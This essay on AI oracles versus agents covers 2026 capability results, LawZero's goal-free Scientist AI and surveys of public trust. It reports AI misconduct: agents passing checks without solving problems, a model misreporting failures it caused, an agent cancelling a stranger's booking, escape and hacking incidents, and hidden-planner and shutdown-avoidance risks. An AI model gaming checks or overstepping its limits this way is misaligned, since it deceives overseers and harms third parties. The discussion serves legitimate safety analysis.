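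Karnofsky was right that capable AI would first reach the public as something that gives answers. But he had pictured a program that lists its options and their scores for people to inspect, and a language model contains no such list. By 2016 he already saw less potential in tools, though still some. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and that it would be extremely hard to see how such systems reach their conclusions.

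Drexler expected many specialised systems, but a single model now does much of the work he had assigned to them. He has since acknowledged that this weakened part of his argument. His description of the market has held up better. Today's genie-like agents, which take one order at a time, are close to what he meant by a service.

In a later note in his essay, Gwern wrote that he had considered the idea that a tool might contain a dangerous planner mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 imitated agents after learning only to predict text. Turning such a model into a working agent took little more than a scaffold. Karnofsky had observed that programmers could replace the instruction to execute a plan with an instruction to display it, and the reverse works just as well. Reinforcement learning on long tasks then made models better at using the tools that scaffolds provided.

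Developers had a commercial reason to turn answering systems into agents, since few customers would want to do a long computer task themselves by following a chatbot's instructions. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as able to fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models use a computer, it scored 72.6% in simulations that took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task.

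### What each way of working produced in 2026

A system that only answers questions can still achieve a great deal. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of them, including many that mathematicians had failed to solve.

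Mathematics suits this approach because everything the model needs is in the question and in what it has already learned, so it doesn't have to contact anyone or wait for an experiment. Readers can also check the answer without trusting the system that produced it. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released came with code that lets a computer check the proof (Xena Project, 2026, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*). Mathematicians have to check the remaining papers, nearly 400, by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after releasing them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*).

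A system that received only one prompt may still have acted as an agent, because the difference between answering and acting depends on what the system could do between the prompt and the result. The traveller with the cancelled flight also typed only one instruction. The number of prompts shows how little help people gave. A model that runs a proof checker on its own drafts is using a tool, though the checker can only accept or reject a proof.

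It is hard to rewrite a large program just by asking an AI questions. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, widely used software for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Anthropic's Claude rewrote the program, which had about 535,000 lines, in 11 days under one engineer's supervision.

With a chatbot that returned 200 lines at a time, the engineer would have needed 2,675 answers. If he took five minutes to paste in each one, run it and copy back the error messages, a single pass would have taken about 28 eight-hour days, and most code needs more than one pass. He would have done little in that time except copy and paste. An agent can run the code, read the errors and try again without him.

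GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agent was slower but larger. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that it ran to more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of it with a team's support, and the AI cost about $120,000. He estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two. Both projects had a great advantage over most work, because the old program already showed what the new one should do.

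Some of the best results come from combining answering with acting. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster a quantum computer can be on certain yes-or-no problems with random inputs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run. The system worked unsupervised, much as an agent would, but it produced an answer in the form of a proof. The research assistants described earlier similarly work through many steps and finish with a document.

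These examples support Gwern's economic argument more clearly than his argument about intelligence. The Bun rewrite needed an agent because it took so many steps, whereas in mathematics a model produced results that took intelligence from a single prompt. A model can also be better at one kind of work than the other. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

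### Is a reasoning model an oracle?

A reasoning model that answers one question without tools is an oracle by the definition used here, even if it writes pages of reasoning first. Under Gwern's broad definition of action, it is also something of an agent, because it has learned when to continue, try another method or stop.

The system's training matters more than the number of pages. Reinforcement learning rewarded its steps for their results, so it is more like a restricted oracle than a non-agentic predictor. Training on checkable problems gives it no incentive to influence readers, but it may still have learned to pass the checks without solving the problems, as OpenAI's agents tried to do.

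Companies rarely train a model only to answer questions, though. GPT-6 Astra solves mathematics problems, and its developers also prepared it to operate a computer. Without its tools, such a model can serve as an oracle, but it is not the transparent planner that Karnofsky had in mind.

### Where agents still fall short

If agents are as useful as the Bun rewrite suggests, they should be able to take over much ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own tasks, including graphic design and research planning, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to an agent.

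Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models averaged 65% in October 2026. They stress that a score of 65% means a failed task, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but designed a chart too cluttered to read. The models generally did better on well-defined work such as coding than on work that required judgement.

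*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for plans to have agents check their own work.

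The finding that no model passed any task is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably at the first attempt. A test that leaves out the tasks models can do will always show them failing. This one also covers only the work of a single small organisation, where much depends on taste and judgement. Still, a model can rank at the top of the benchmarks and produce work that an employer would send back.

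This limits the economic argument for agents. Suppose an employee needs ten hours to write a report, and an agent drafts it in an hour, but the employee then spends three hours checking and repairing the draft. The agent saves the employee 70% of the time, but making it ten times faster would not shorten those three hours. An agent whose work always needs this much repair is, in practice, a tool that produces drafts. With the basic charts, the output became good enough that checking took little effort, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

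## Can an AI be very capable and have no goals?

Narrow systems without goals are common. A weather model can predict a storm better than any person, and nothing in its training rewards one kind of weather over another. It is less clear whether a system could answer questions about almost anything, including people and their plans, and still have no preference about what happens. Today's chatbots don't settle this question, because their training already makes them goal-directed to some degree.

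LawZero is trying to build a very capable AI with no goals, which it calls Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025 without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned the proposal into definitions, requirements and proofs. The central part of Scientist AI is a predictor, which takes a statement with some context and outputs the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05.

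### Recording who said what

Ordinary language models learn from text as people wrote it. If thousands of new web pages said that the Earth is flat, a model trained on them would become more likely to say the same. Scientist AI would convert the text into records before training. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems would be recorded as facts. Nearly everything else would be recorded as a claim, with who made it and when, so the predictor would learn from the flat-Earth pages only about the people who wrote them.

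*AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The record is evidence that the company made the statement, but the predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe.

LawZero also expects this step to keep the predictor from picking up human drives. For example, a story about a robot that lies to avoid being switched off is recorded as the fact that an author wrote such a story. The predictor may have to estimate how likely the author was to write it, but it does not learn to speak as the robot.

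### Weighing the evidence

The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that someone with unlimited computing power would reach by starting from initial beliefs, called the prior, and updating them on all the data. For each hypothesis, they would multiply its prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

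Suppose the product is a heater, and the only evidence about its safety is the company's statement that it is safe. Of every 1,000 comparable heaters, 900 are safe and 100 are not. Companies describe 891 of the safe heaters (99%) and 90 of the unsafe ones (90%) as safe. So of the 981 heaters that companies call safe, 891 are, or 90.8%. The statement raises the probability that the heater is safe by less than one percentage point, because the company would probably have made it either way.

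An independent test would be better evidence. If 95% of safe heaters pass it and only 20% of unsafe ones do, a pass raises the probability that the heater is safe to 97.9%. Copies of the company's statement should add almost nothing, but if the system treated 50 copies as independent statements, the probability would reach 99.9%. Recording each statement's source and date helps the predictor identify copies.

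Scientist AI would apply the same method to whole theories of how the world works. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues give shorter theories a higher prior probability. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves that probability, so ten extra bits make the theory 1,024 times less likely before any data is considered. If two theories are equally short and fit the data equally well, the predictor averages their answers. For example, if one theory predicts that a drug is harmless and the other that it is deadly, the predictor gives about a 50% probability that it is deadly. A network trained in the usual way might settle on one theory and give a confident wrong answer.

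No computer can calculate this posterior exactly, so a neural network approximates it. More computing power improves the approximation but cannot make up for missing data. An answer of 90.8% can be exactly right given the evidence, even if the heater later catches fire.

### Breaking a question into parts

A second component, the explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might help with a question, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. For the heater, the explainer might propose "the company tested the heater before making its statement". Suppose the predictor gives this a probability of 40%. The chance that the heater is safe is 98% if the company tested it and 86% if it didn't. The weighted average is 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 86%, which is 90.8% again. But the user can now see that the answer depends largely on whether the test took place, and can try to find out.

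Fornasiere and colleagues argue that this component does not have to be neutral, as long as the predictor that checks its proposals is. Similarly, a teacher can use a proof from a student she does not trust if she checks every line.

When the evidence is somebody's claim, such as "the heater is safe", the explainer must also include the claim itself among its statements. Outside science and mathematics, most training data consist of claims, and without this requirement the predictor might get too little practice at judging whether they are true. The predictor could still learn to treat "the heater is safe" as if it meant "people would say that the heater is safe". In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that one underlying fact explains many measurements, complaints and conflicting claims more briefly than a separate account of each speaker would. They treat this as an assumption that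 needs testing. It seems reasonable for heaters, because dangerous ones cause fires, which leave records, but it is weaker for subjects on which nearly everyone has made the same mistake.

### When the system withholds an answer

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold runs a check called the guardrail. It uses the predictor to get two more probabilities, which are the chances of a designer-specified harm with and without releasing the answer. If releasing the answer would raise the chance of harm by too much, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

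For the heater, the harm might be a house fire. Suppose the chance of one is 0.10% if the system withholds its answer and 0.12% if it releases it, because some buyers would read "91% safe" and become careless. The odds rise by a factor of 1.2. If the designers allow a factor of up to 1.5, the user gets the answer.

In an example from LawZero, a user enters the statement that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm. If the chance of harm would otherwise have been 1%, releasing the estimate multiplies the odds of harm by about 42, so the scaffold withholds it.

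A limit on how much an answer can multiply the odds of harm may block a small increase in a rare risk but allow a much larger increase in a common one. Raising a risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 multiplies the odds by ten. Raising a risk from 50% to 55% multiplies them by only 1.2, although it adds far more expected harm. Designers might therefore want to limit the absolute increase in risk as well.

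The comparison also assumes that not answering is the cautious choice. That is wrong when a nurse asks whether a patient has had a dangerous dose, and Bengio and colleagues note that such cases need a separate analysis. Someone also has to define the harm, and Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

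### Why flattery would earn no reward

In the 2026 paper, training is consequence-invariant if the effects of people using the predictor's answers do not influence the training objective, how each update works, or the choice of which version to keep. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of answers, including its own, but training never favours it for causing them.

Suppose the heater company's manager asks whether the heater is safe, and gives a thumbs-up for a yes. Training on such ratings pushes chatbots towards sycophancy. But the predictor learns from a dataset that was complete before the manager asked, and his rating does not affect its score. Moving its answer from 90.8% to 99%, towards the yes he wants, would take it further from the posterior and worsen its score.

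Developers could break this rule without meaning to. If they trained ten versions of the predictor and kept the one customers liked best, they would be selecting for an effect on customers, even though no single update rewarded it. A company that sells the predictor would be tempted to do this.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of the rule, based on symmetry. Suppose a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and published forecasts influence its direction. Because nothing in the past distinguishes left from right, a consequence-invariant predictor must treat mirror-image futures alike, so it cannot keep pushing the marker towards a point five steps to the right of the start. It could still push the marker towards the starting point, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on whether an outcome has an equally likely counterpart that can be put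 into a question. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how often this is true of outcomes that people care about.

### The safety bound

Training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident, even if it never rewards steering. The paper's main safety result, Theorem 5.26, puts an upper bound on the chance of this.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem sorts all possible predictors into groups with similar training error. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the network's settings are random. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any group. At every stage of training, the chance of having a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. For example, if at most one predictor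 in a trillion is dangerous in any group before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a billion.

The proof is short, so the argument depends on whether *R* and *C* are small. The case for a small *R* is that a harm such as escaping human control requires many false safety judgements that all support the same plan, and few random patterns of error would do that. The case for a small *C* is that training gets no signal about which predictors are dangerous, so it does not directly favour them. Reinforcement learning on outcomes would supply such a signal.

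To show how small *R* might be, Bengio and colleagues describe a predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require it to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

But errors cluster, as they do in agents' long tasks. A predictor that generally underestimated the harm of flattery could misjudge all 10,000 replies because of that one fault, and the share of such predictors might be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, but the paper acknowledges that its argument for rarity is weaker if harmful errors follow patterns in which predictors easily vary. Clustering makes *R* hard to estimate, and nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly. Researchers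 could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error, but failing to find them would not prove that *R* is small.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound covers only harm from misalignment in the predictor, not mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or harm done by people who deliberately misuse accurate answers. It also depends on the posterior's estimates of danger. If nothing in the data indicates that a chemical is poisonous, even a perfect predictor will underestimate the danger, and so will the guardrail.

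The bound is most useful for harms that take many coordinated errors, and much less useful for harms that need only one answer, such as a method for breaking widely used cryptography.

A series of answers can also be dangerous even if each one is acceptable alone. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, so it could let such a series through even if the system's probabilities were perfect. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately require the total risk over the whole period of use to stay below the limit. Designers would have to check this for each use.

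The paper also leaves several problems to later work, including hostile inputs, deliberately manipulated training data and interacting predictors. It gives reasons to expect some resistance to prompt injection, since the system would record "ignore previous instructions" as something somebody wrote. But this protection would fail if an attacker could fool the software that makes the records.

### Are forecasts useful if they ignore their own effects?

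In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the predictor about an imaginary world where its answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes the answer immediately. This is close to the counterfactual oracle and has the same weakness, because a forecast for a world where nobody acts on it may be of little use.

The 2026 design addresses this objection by predicting what would happen if the system published a particular answer. The scaffold tries different answers and looks for those that would still be accurate after publication. In the earlier example of a newspaper forecasting a bank run, probabilities of 10%, 60% and 90% would all pass. The scaffold then chooses among them by an explicit rule that people can inspect.

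One rule, suggested by Fornasiere and colleagues, is to ignore consequences and pick the answer that leaves the future most uncertain. In the bank example that is 60%, which would make a run more likely than not. The 2026 paper allows the scaffold to prefer the less harmful answer, which is 10%. This is better for the bank's customers, but the system as a whole is then steering events. Unlike with a manipulative oracle, people chose the direction and can see the rule.

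The predictor also has to be right about the effects of answers that nobody has published. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described this as an open problem.

### When a predictor becomes a player

Suppose a program labels chess moves with the probability that each leads to a win. Its training rewarded only accurate labels, so by LawZero's definition it has no goal. If someone adds a line of code that always plays the move with the highest probability, the combined system tries to win, although the labelling program has not changed. A general predictor likewise becomes an agent when a scaffold carries out its answers.

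Bengio and colleagues accept this, but reply that the agency would be in the scaffold's code, where people can read and audit it, rather than hidden in the network's weights. The chess program's goal is one visible line of code that can be deleted, whereas a goal that training has spread across billions of weights can't be removed this way.

A visible goal can still be unsafe to pursue. Bengio and colleagues recognised in 2025 that asking the system for plans could bring back instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown, even without a reward. The guardrail would then have to catch those goals. The safety bound does not cover agents built from the predictor.

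For a public version of the predictor, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest blocking questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. That would make the predictor harder to turn into an agent, but it would also block many ordinary questions about agents, such as how a rival firm will respond to a price cut.

### Could an agent form inside the predictor?

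A predictor that forecasts human behaviour well must represent people's plans, and it may do this most easily by planning itself. Training could therefore produce a planning process inside the network that has its own goal and gives accurate answers except when a false one would serve that goal.

In both papers, Bengio and colleagues distinguish modelling an agent from being one. A historian, for example, can explain a general's attack without wanting it to succeed. They also argue that a theory with a hidden agenda takes extra bits to describe, which lowers its prior probability, and that planning a takeover would use computing power that the network needs for accurate prediction. Deceptive answers would also differ from the posterior, so training would penalise them. Since the explainer's reasons are written out in words, auditors might notice a hidden agent.

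The argument from simplicity is weaker than it looks. It shows that the posterior is unlikely to give high probability to theories with hidden agendas, but the network only approximates the posterior, and its weights are not written as short theories. A compact planning process might even help the network predict, because one general method of planning takes less space than a separate description of every plan that people make. Planning ability would therefore not always add complexity, though this does not show that the process would have a goal of its own.

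Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs that never appear in the explainer's statements. They rely on the safety bound for this case, because a hidden agent would still need to give a coordinated pattern of false answers. This is a good reply if *R* and *C* are small, but nobody yet knows how to measure them.

### Would it be capable enough?

The best argument that a goal-free system could be very capable is that a short description of the world can be used to answer a huge number of questions. The rules of Go fit on a page but are enough to generate unlimited practice games. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues propose using the system's theories to generate artificial examples, so that the predictor can keep improving without more real-world data.

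They also argue that such a system could do much of the work of science without acting. Suppose a heater overheats, and the cause is either a faulty thermostat or a blocked fan. The system recommends a test that would give a different result in each case, and a person carries it out. The system can rank tests by how much they should reduce uncertainty, without having any drive to reduce it. But a project that needs thousands of tests would still face the delays that led developers to build agents.

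So far these are arguments about a design, not results from a working system. The 2026 paper lists what the software for recording sources must do but gives no finished algorithm for it. Its accuracy claims hold in the limit of enough data and computing power, and it does not test whether current training methods could reach the required ability. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the proposed ways of approximating the posterior over theories only on short theories in particular fields. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was under way and that LawZero was testing each component as it went.

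Cost is another obstacle. The podcast host Robert Wiblin reports, from an April 2026 interview with Bengio, that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support. Building a model on the scale of the leading companies' models would cost billions. LawZero could reuse much of the existing technology, since the main changes are to the training objective and the data format.

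Wiblin suggested to Bengio that companies would already be investing in predictors trained without rewards for outcomes if this approach produced more capable models. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small changes to their current methods. His answer may explain why companies have not tried the approach, but it is not evidence that the approach would work. Reinforcement learning has already made models better at many tasks, and no experiment has shown that a predictor trained without rewards for outcomes can match those models.

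### Using the predictor to check agents

In the short term, LawZero wants to use a predictor as a guardrail for agents that other companies have built, so its plan does not depend on the world giving up agents. Before an agent installs a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the chances that the patch fixes the flaw, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness. Explicit rules would then allow the action, block it or send it to a person.

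Lu and Bengio describe a case in which such a check might have helped. An Australian man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not verify who was cancelling a reservation, and it tested this by removing the first person on the list. The man had not asked for that and told the agent to reverse it, but the agent could not. A guardrail could have predicted that the cancellation would take away another customer's place, but it would have blocked the action only if its designers had counted that as a harm.

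In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed that the guardrail handle vague rules by considering every plausible interpretation and rejecting an action that is likely to violate any of them. This would block more harmful actions but also more harmless ones, and people might respond by raising the threshold for rejection. Bengio and colleagues also want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since a more capable agent could find actions whose danger the guardrail fails to predict. Guarding the most capable agents would then require a predictor of similar scale and cost.

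For its first, less ambitious guardrails, LawZero plans to adapt existing language models, which have already learned to imitate people and, in most cases, to please them. These guardrails could be useful as an extra check, but the argument for the safety bound does not apply to them, because it assumes a predictor trained from scratch on records of who said what.

The longer-term plan is to build an agent from the predictor. Bengio told Wiblin that a scaffold could query the predictor for the probability that each action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then use those probabilities to choose an action. He said the same kind of mathematics could provide similar guarantees for an agent trained in a modified way. The paper published three months later proves its result only for the predictor and leaves the safety of agents built from it to future work.

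## Do people judge an AI that acts differently from one that advises?

Surveys generally find that people are more willing to let AI advise them than act for them. The size of this difference depends on the question's wording and the stakes, and most general polls on AI do not separate advising from acting.

### Wide use, little approval

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults from February 17 to 23, 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Asked "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?", 49% said yes, up from 33% in August 2024. The 2024 question began "Have you ever used", and Pew put it only to people who had heard of chatbots, counting everyone else as non-users. The new wording probably doesn't explain the rise, because someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could answer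 yes to the old question and no to the new one.

The same survey asked about the "impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on society over the next 20 years". Of the respondents, 16% expected it to be very or somewhat positive, 40% expected it to be negative, 31% expected equal amounts of good and harm, and 13% were not sure. They were a little more hopeful about the effect on themselves, with 23% expecting it to be positive and 31% negative. Most (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

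In Pew's survey, 61% of chatbot users said that chatbots help their productivity, and 58% said that chatbots help them stay informed. But Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) point out in *Americans and AI 2026* that adults under 30, who stand out for their use of AI, are also the most likely to expect harm from it. According to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

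Agents are very unlikely to be the main reason for this disapproval. When Pew asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% named AI agents. A poll about "AI" in February 2026 therefore mostly measured opinions of systems that answer questions.

### Advice, purchases and decisions

The clearest comparison of advising and acting comes from a December 2025 YouGov survey that asked 1,287 US adults which retail tasks they trusted AI to do. Of those adults, 65% trusted it to compare prices, 59% to help find items and 44% to recommend products, but only 14% trusted it to place orders for them.

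The difference was larger among older people. Among baby boomers, 66% trusted AI to compare prices and 12% trusted it to place orders, a gap of 54 points. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, the figures were 51% and about 20%, a gap of 31 points. The gap was smaller for Generation Z because more of them trusted AI to place orders and fewer trusted it to compare prices.

Placing an order also puts money at risk straight away, so people may be objecting to the stakes as much as to the action.

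Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* comes closer to isolating the effect of letting AI act, because respondents considered different roles for AI in the same decision. Of 5,154 US adults surveyed in July 2026, 34% would let AI assist with hiring as long as it did not make the final decision. Fewer than 10% would let it make the final decision without supervision, and the share was similarly low for loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. But between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, did not want AI used at all. People who accept AI's advice but not its decisions are therefore a large minority, outnumbered by those who reject both.

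A small study of in-car assistants suggests that a function's consequences matter more to people than whether the system informs or acts. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) asked 126 people, nearly all in Germany, how much autonomy an assistant should have for various functions. Weather updates, which only inform, got the highest average rating, 2.77. Changing the colour or brightness of the cabin lights, an action the driver can reverse, came second at 2.48. Traffic news, which also only informs, got 1.77, below the lights and about the same as changing the driving mode (1.73) or controlling the navigation (1.72).

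### Why surveys about shopping agents disagree

Estimates of how many people would let AI buy things for them range from under 10% to nearly 70%. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans on April 7 and found that 56% would not let an AI agent shop for them at all, while another 24% would insist on approving every transaction. A different YouGov survey of the same size found that 42% were very or somewhat likely to let AI make purchases. The marketing agency Croud put the share at 69%, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026).

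| Survey | What respondents would accept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | An agent that shops autonomously and completes purchases | 9% |
| YouGov, April 2026 | An agent that spends more than $25 without approval | 10% |
| YouGov, December 2025 | AI that places orders for them | 14% |
| Accenture | An agent that makes the final choice within set limits, before the customer pays | 32% |
| YouGov, second shopping-agent survey | "Very or somewhat likely" to let AI make purchases | 42% |
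| Croud, August 2026 | AI that buys something without approval of that transaction | 69% |

These figures cannot be averaged because they come from different questions. Someone who would let AI reorder washing powder, and nothing else, belongs in Croud's 69% but could truthfully tell YouGov that they don't trust AI to place their orders. The question behind the 42% did not distinguish between purchases the customer approves and purchases made without approval. It also apparently had no "unsure" option, since the likely and unlikely answers add up to 100%.

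Question wording also affects support for letting AI make decisions about people. In YouGov's survey of June 26–29, 2026, 25% said they would definitely or probably let AI decide whether they got a mortgage or loan without human oversight. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than 10% would let AI make the final decision on loans. Rutgers offered the option of AI that only assists, and some people who would accept AI decisions if asked only about those probably choose that option when it is available.

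The figure that deserves the most suspicion, also from Accenture, is that 74% of consumers trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend (Hale, 2026, *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*). Such a comparison means little without a specific task, since a driver may trust a navigation app more than her best friend to find the fastest route and still give the friend her spare keys. In the same research, only 9% would let an agent complete purchases by itself, which is strange if three-quarters really trust it more than a close friend. When YouGov named a task, 13% of Americans said they mostly or completely trust AI for shopping advice, compared with 53% for personal recommendations. Accenture also has a commercial interest in showing that consumers are ready for AI, because it advises companies on adopting it.

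Pollsters with less stake in the results, such as Rutgers and YouGov, also have a sampling problem. They survey volunteers online and weight the answers to match the population. These volunteers may be more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and education, so the surveys may overstate how many Americans would let AI act.

### Experiments on machines that decide

Survey respondents have to imagine the AI system they are asked about, and they may imagine very different ones. An experiment can describe the same system to everyone and change only whether it advises or acts.

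*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies. In the first six, people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. They objected even when the decision turned out well, so fear of bad results cannot fully explain the objection. People who thought machines less able to think and feel tended to object more.

The last three studies tested ways to make such machines more acceptable. In one, people found it more acceptable for the machine to advise a human doctor, who then decided, than for the machine to decide. The other two described the machine as more able to feel, or as more expert. Bigman and Gray concluded that some of these changes were promising but that the aversion is hard to eliminate. This fits the Rutgers result, in which giving AI a smaller role persuaded some people, but about half remained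 opposed.

The experiments concern moral decisions, such as whether a patient should have risky surgery, so they don't show that people would object to a machine that books a table. They also used written descriptions of machines, four years before ChatGPT came out. Rutgers found a similar pattern in people who now use AI themselves, but its survey is not a replication because it did not randomly assign people to read about an adviser or a decision-maker.

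Two better-known lines of research seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people bet money on either a statistical model's or a human's forecasts of outcomes such as how well business students would do. People who had watched the model work were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the human, because they lost confidence in the model faster than in a person after similar mistakes. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had people make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. People changed their estimates more when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm than when the same advice was attributed to other people.

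The two papers' results are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had mostly not seen the algorithm fail, and they kept control of the final answer. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Neither paper compared an algorithm that advises with one that acts, so "algorithm aversion" is a poor name for reluctance to use agents.

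In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and that a very small permitted adjustment worked about as well as a large one. If the same is true of agents, an approval step may reassure users even when it gives them little real control. For example, users who approve actions without reading them may trust the agent more, although the step makes it no safer.

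People may also want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy. A March 2026 survey found that most Americans would want a person to help read medical scans even if an AI tool were proven more accurate (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). An AI that reads scans only gives an answer, so people are also reluctant to rely solely on systems that advise.

### Who gets the blame

People may accept an AI's advice more readily than its actions because, with advice, it is clear who made the decision. If an agent buys the traveller a bad ticket, she may blame the agent, the company that sold the agent, or herself for using it.

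*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) studied what makes something seem responsible. More than 2,000 people compared pairs of characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot, on mental capacities such as feeling pain and making plans. Their answers fell along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the capacity to feel. Agency here means how able something seems to plan, remember, communicate and control itself, not how many tools it has. The more agency a character seemed to have, the more punishment people thought it would deserve if it had caused a death. People rated the robot as having some agency and almost no experience.

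An AI agent that buys a ticket plans more visibly than a chatbot that describes how to buy one, so people might blame the agent more. But people also judge agency by memory, thought and communication, and a chatbot appears to have all three. The 2007 study did not compare answering with acting, so it does not show how large any difference would be.

People may also be less honest when a machine acts for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies. In the basic task, people saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves. Others had a machine report it, either by writing explicit rules for it or by setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Only 12% to 16% of those who set a goal were honest.

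A person who wants to cheat using explicit rules has to write something like "if the die shows one, report six", but a person who sets a goal can ask for more profit and let the machine misreport the roll. People give agents goals, such as "get me the largest refund you can". That instruction doesn't ask for a false claim, but the person who typed it may not look closely at how the agent got the money.

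Köbis and colleagues also compared human helpers with language models. People did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked other people, but the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the human helpers. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced such compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models dated from around 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The effect of vague goals on users does not depend on the model, so there is less reason to think it has changed.

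These experiments compare delegating a task with doing it oneself, not with asking a chatbot for advice. Still, a chatbot's user has to write the false report themselves, and the results suggest that having to do so stops many people from lying.

### Did the incidents of 2026 change opinion?

If people react to AI that acts, the news that agents had broken into other companies' systems should have changed their views. OpenAI's disclosure was in the news by July 22 (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, July 22, 2026). Anthropic's followed about a week later (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, July 31, 2026).

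The best test would be to ask the same people the same question about agents before and after those dates, but no pollster appears to have published such a survey. The available polls cover AI in general, and few repeat a question over that period.

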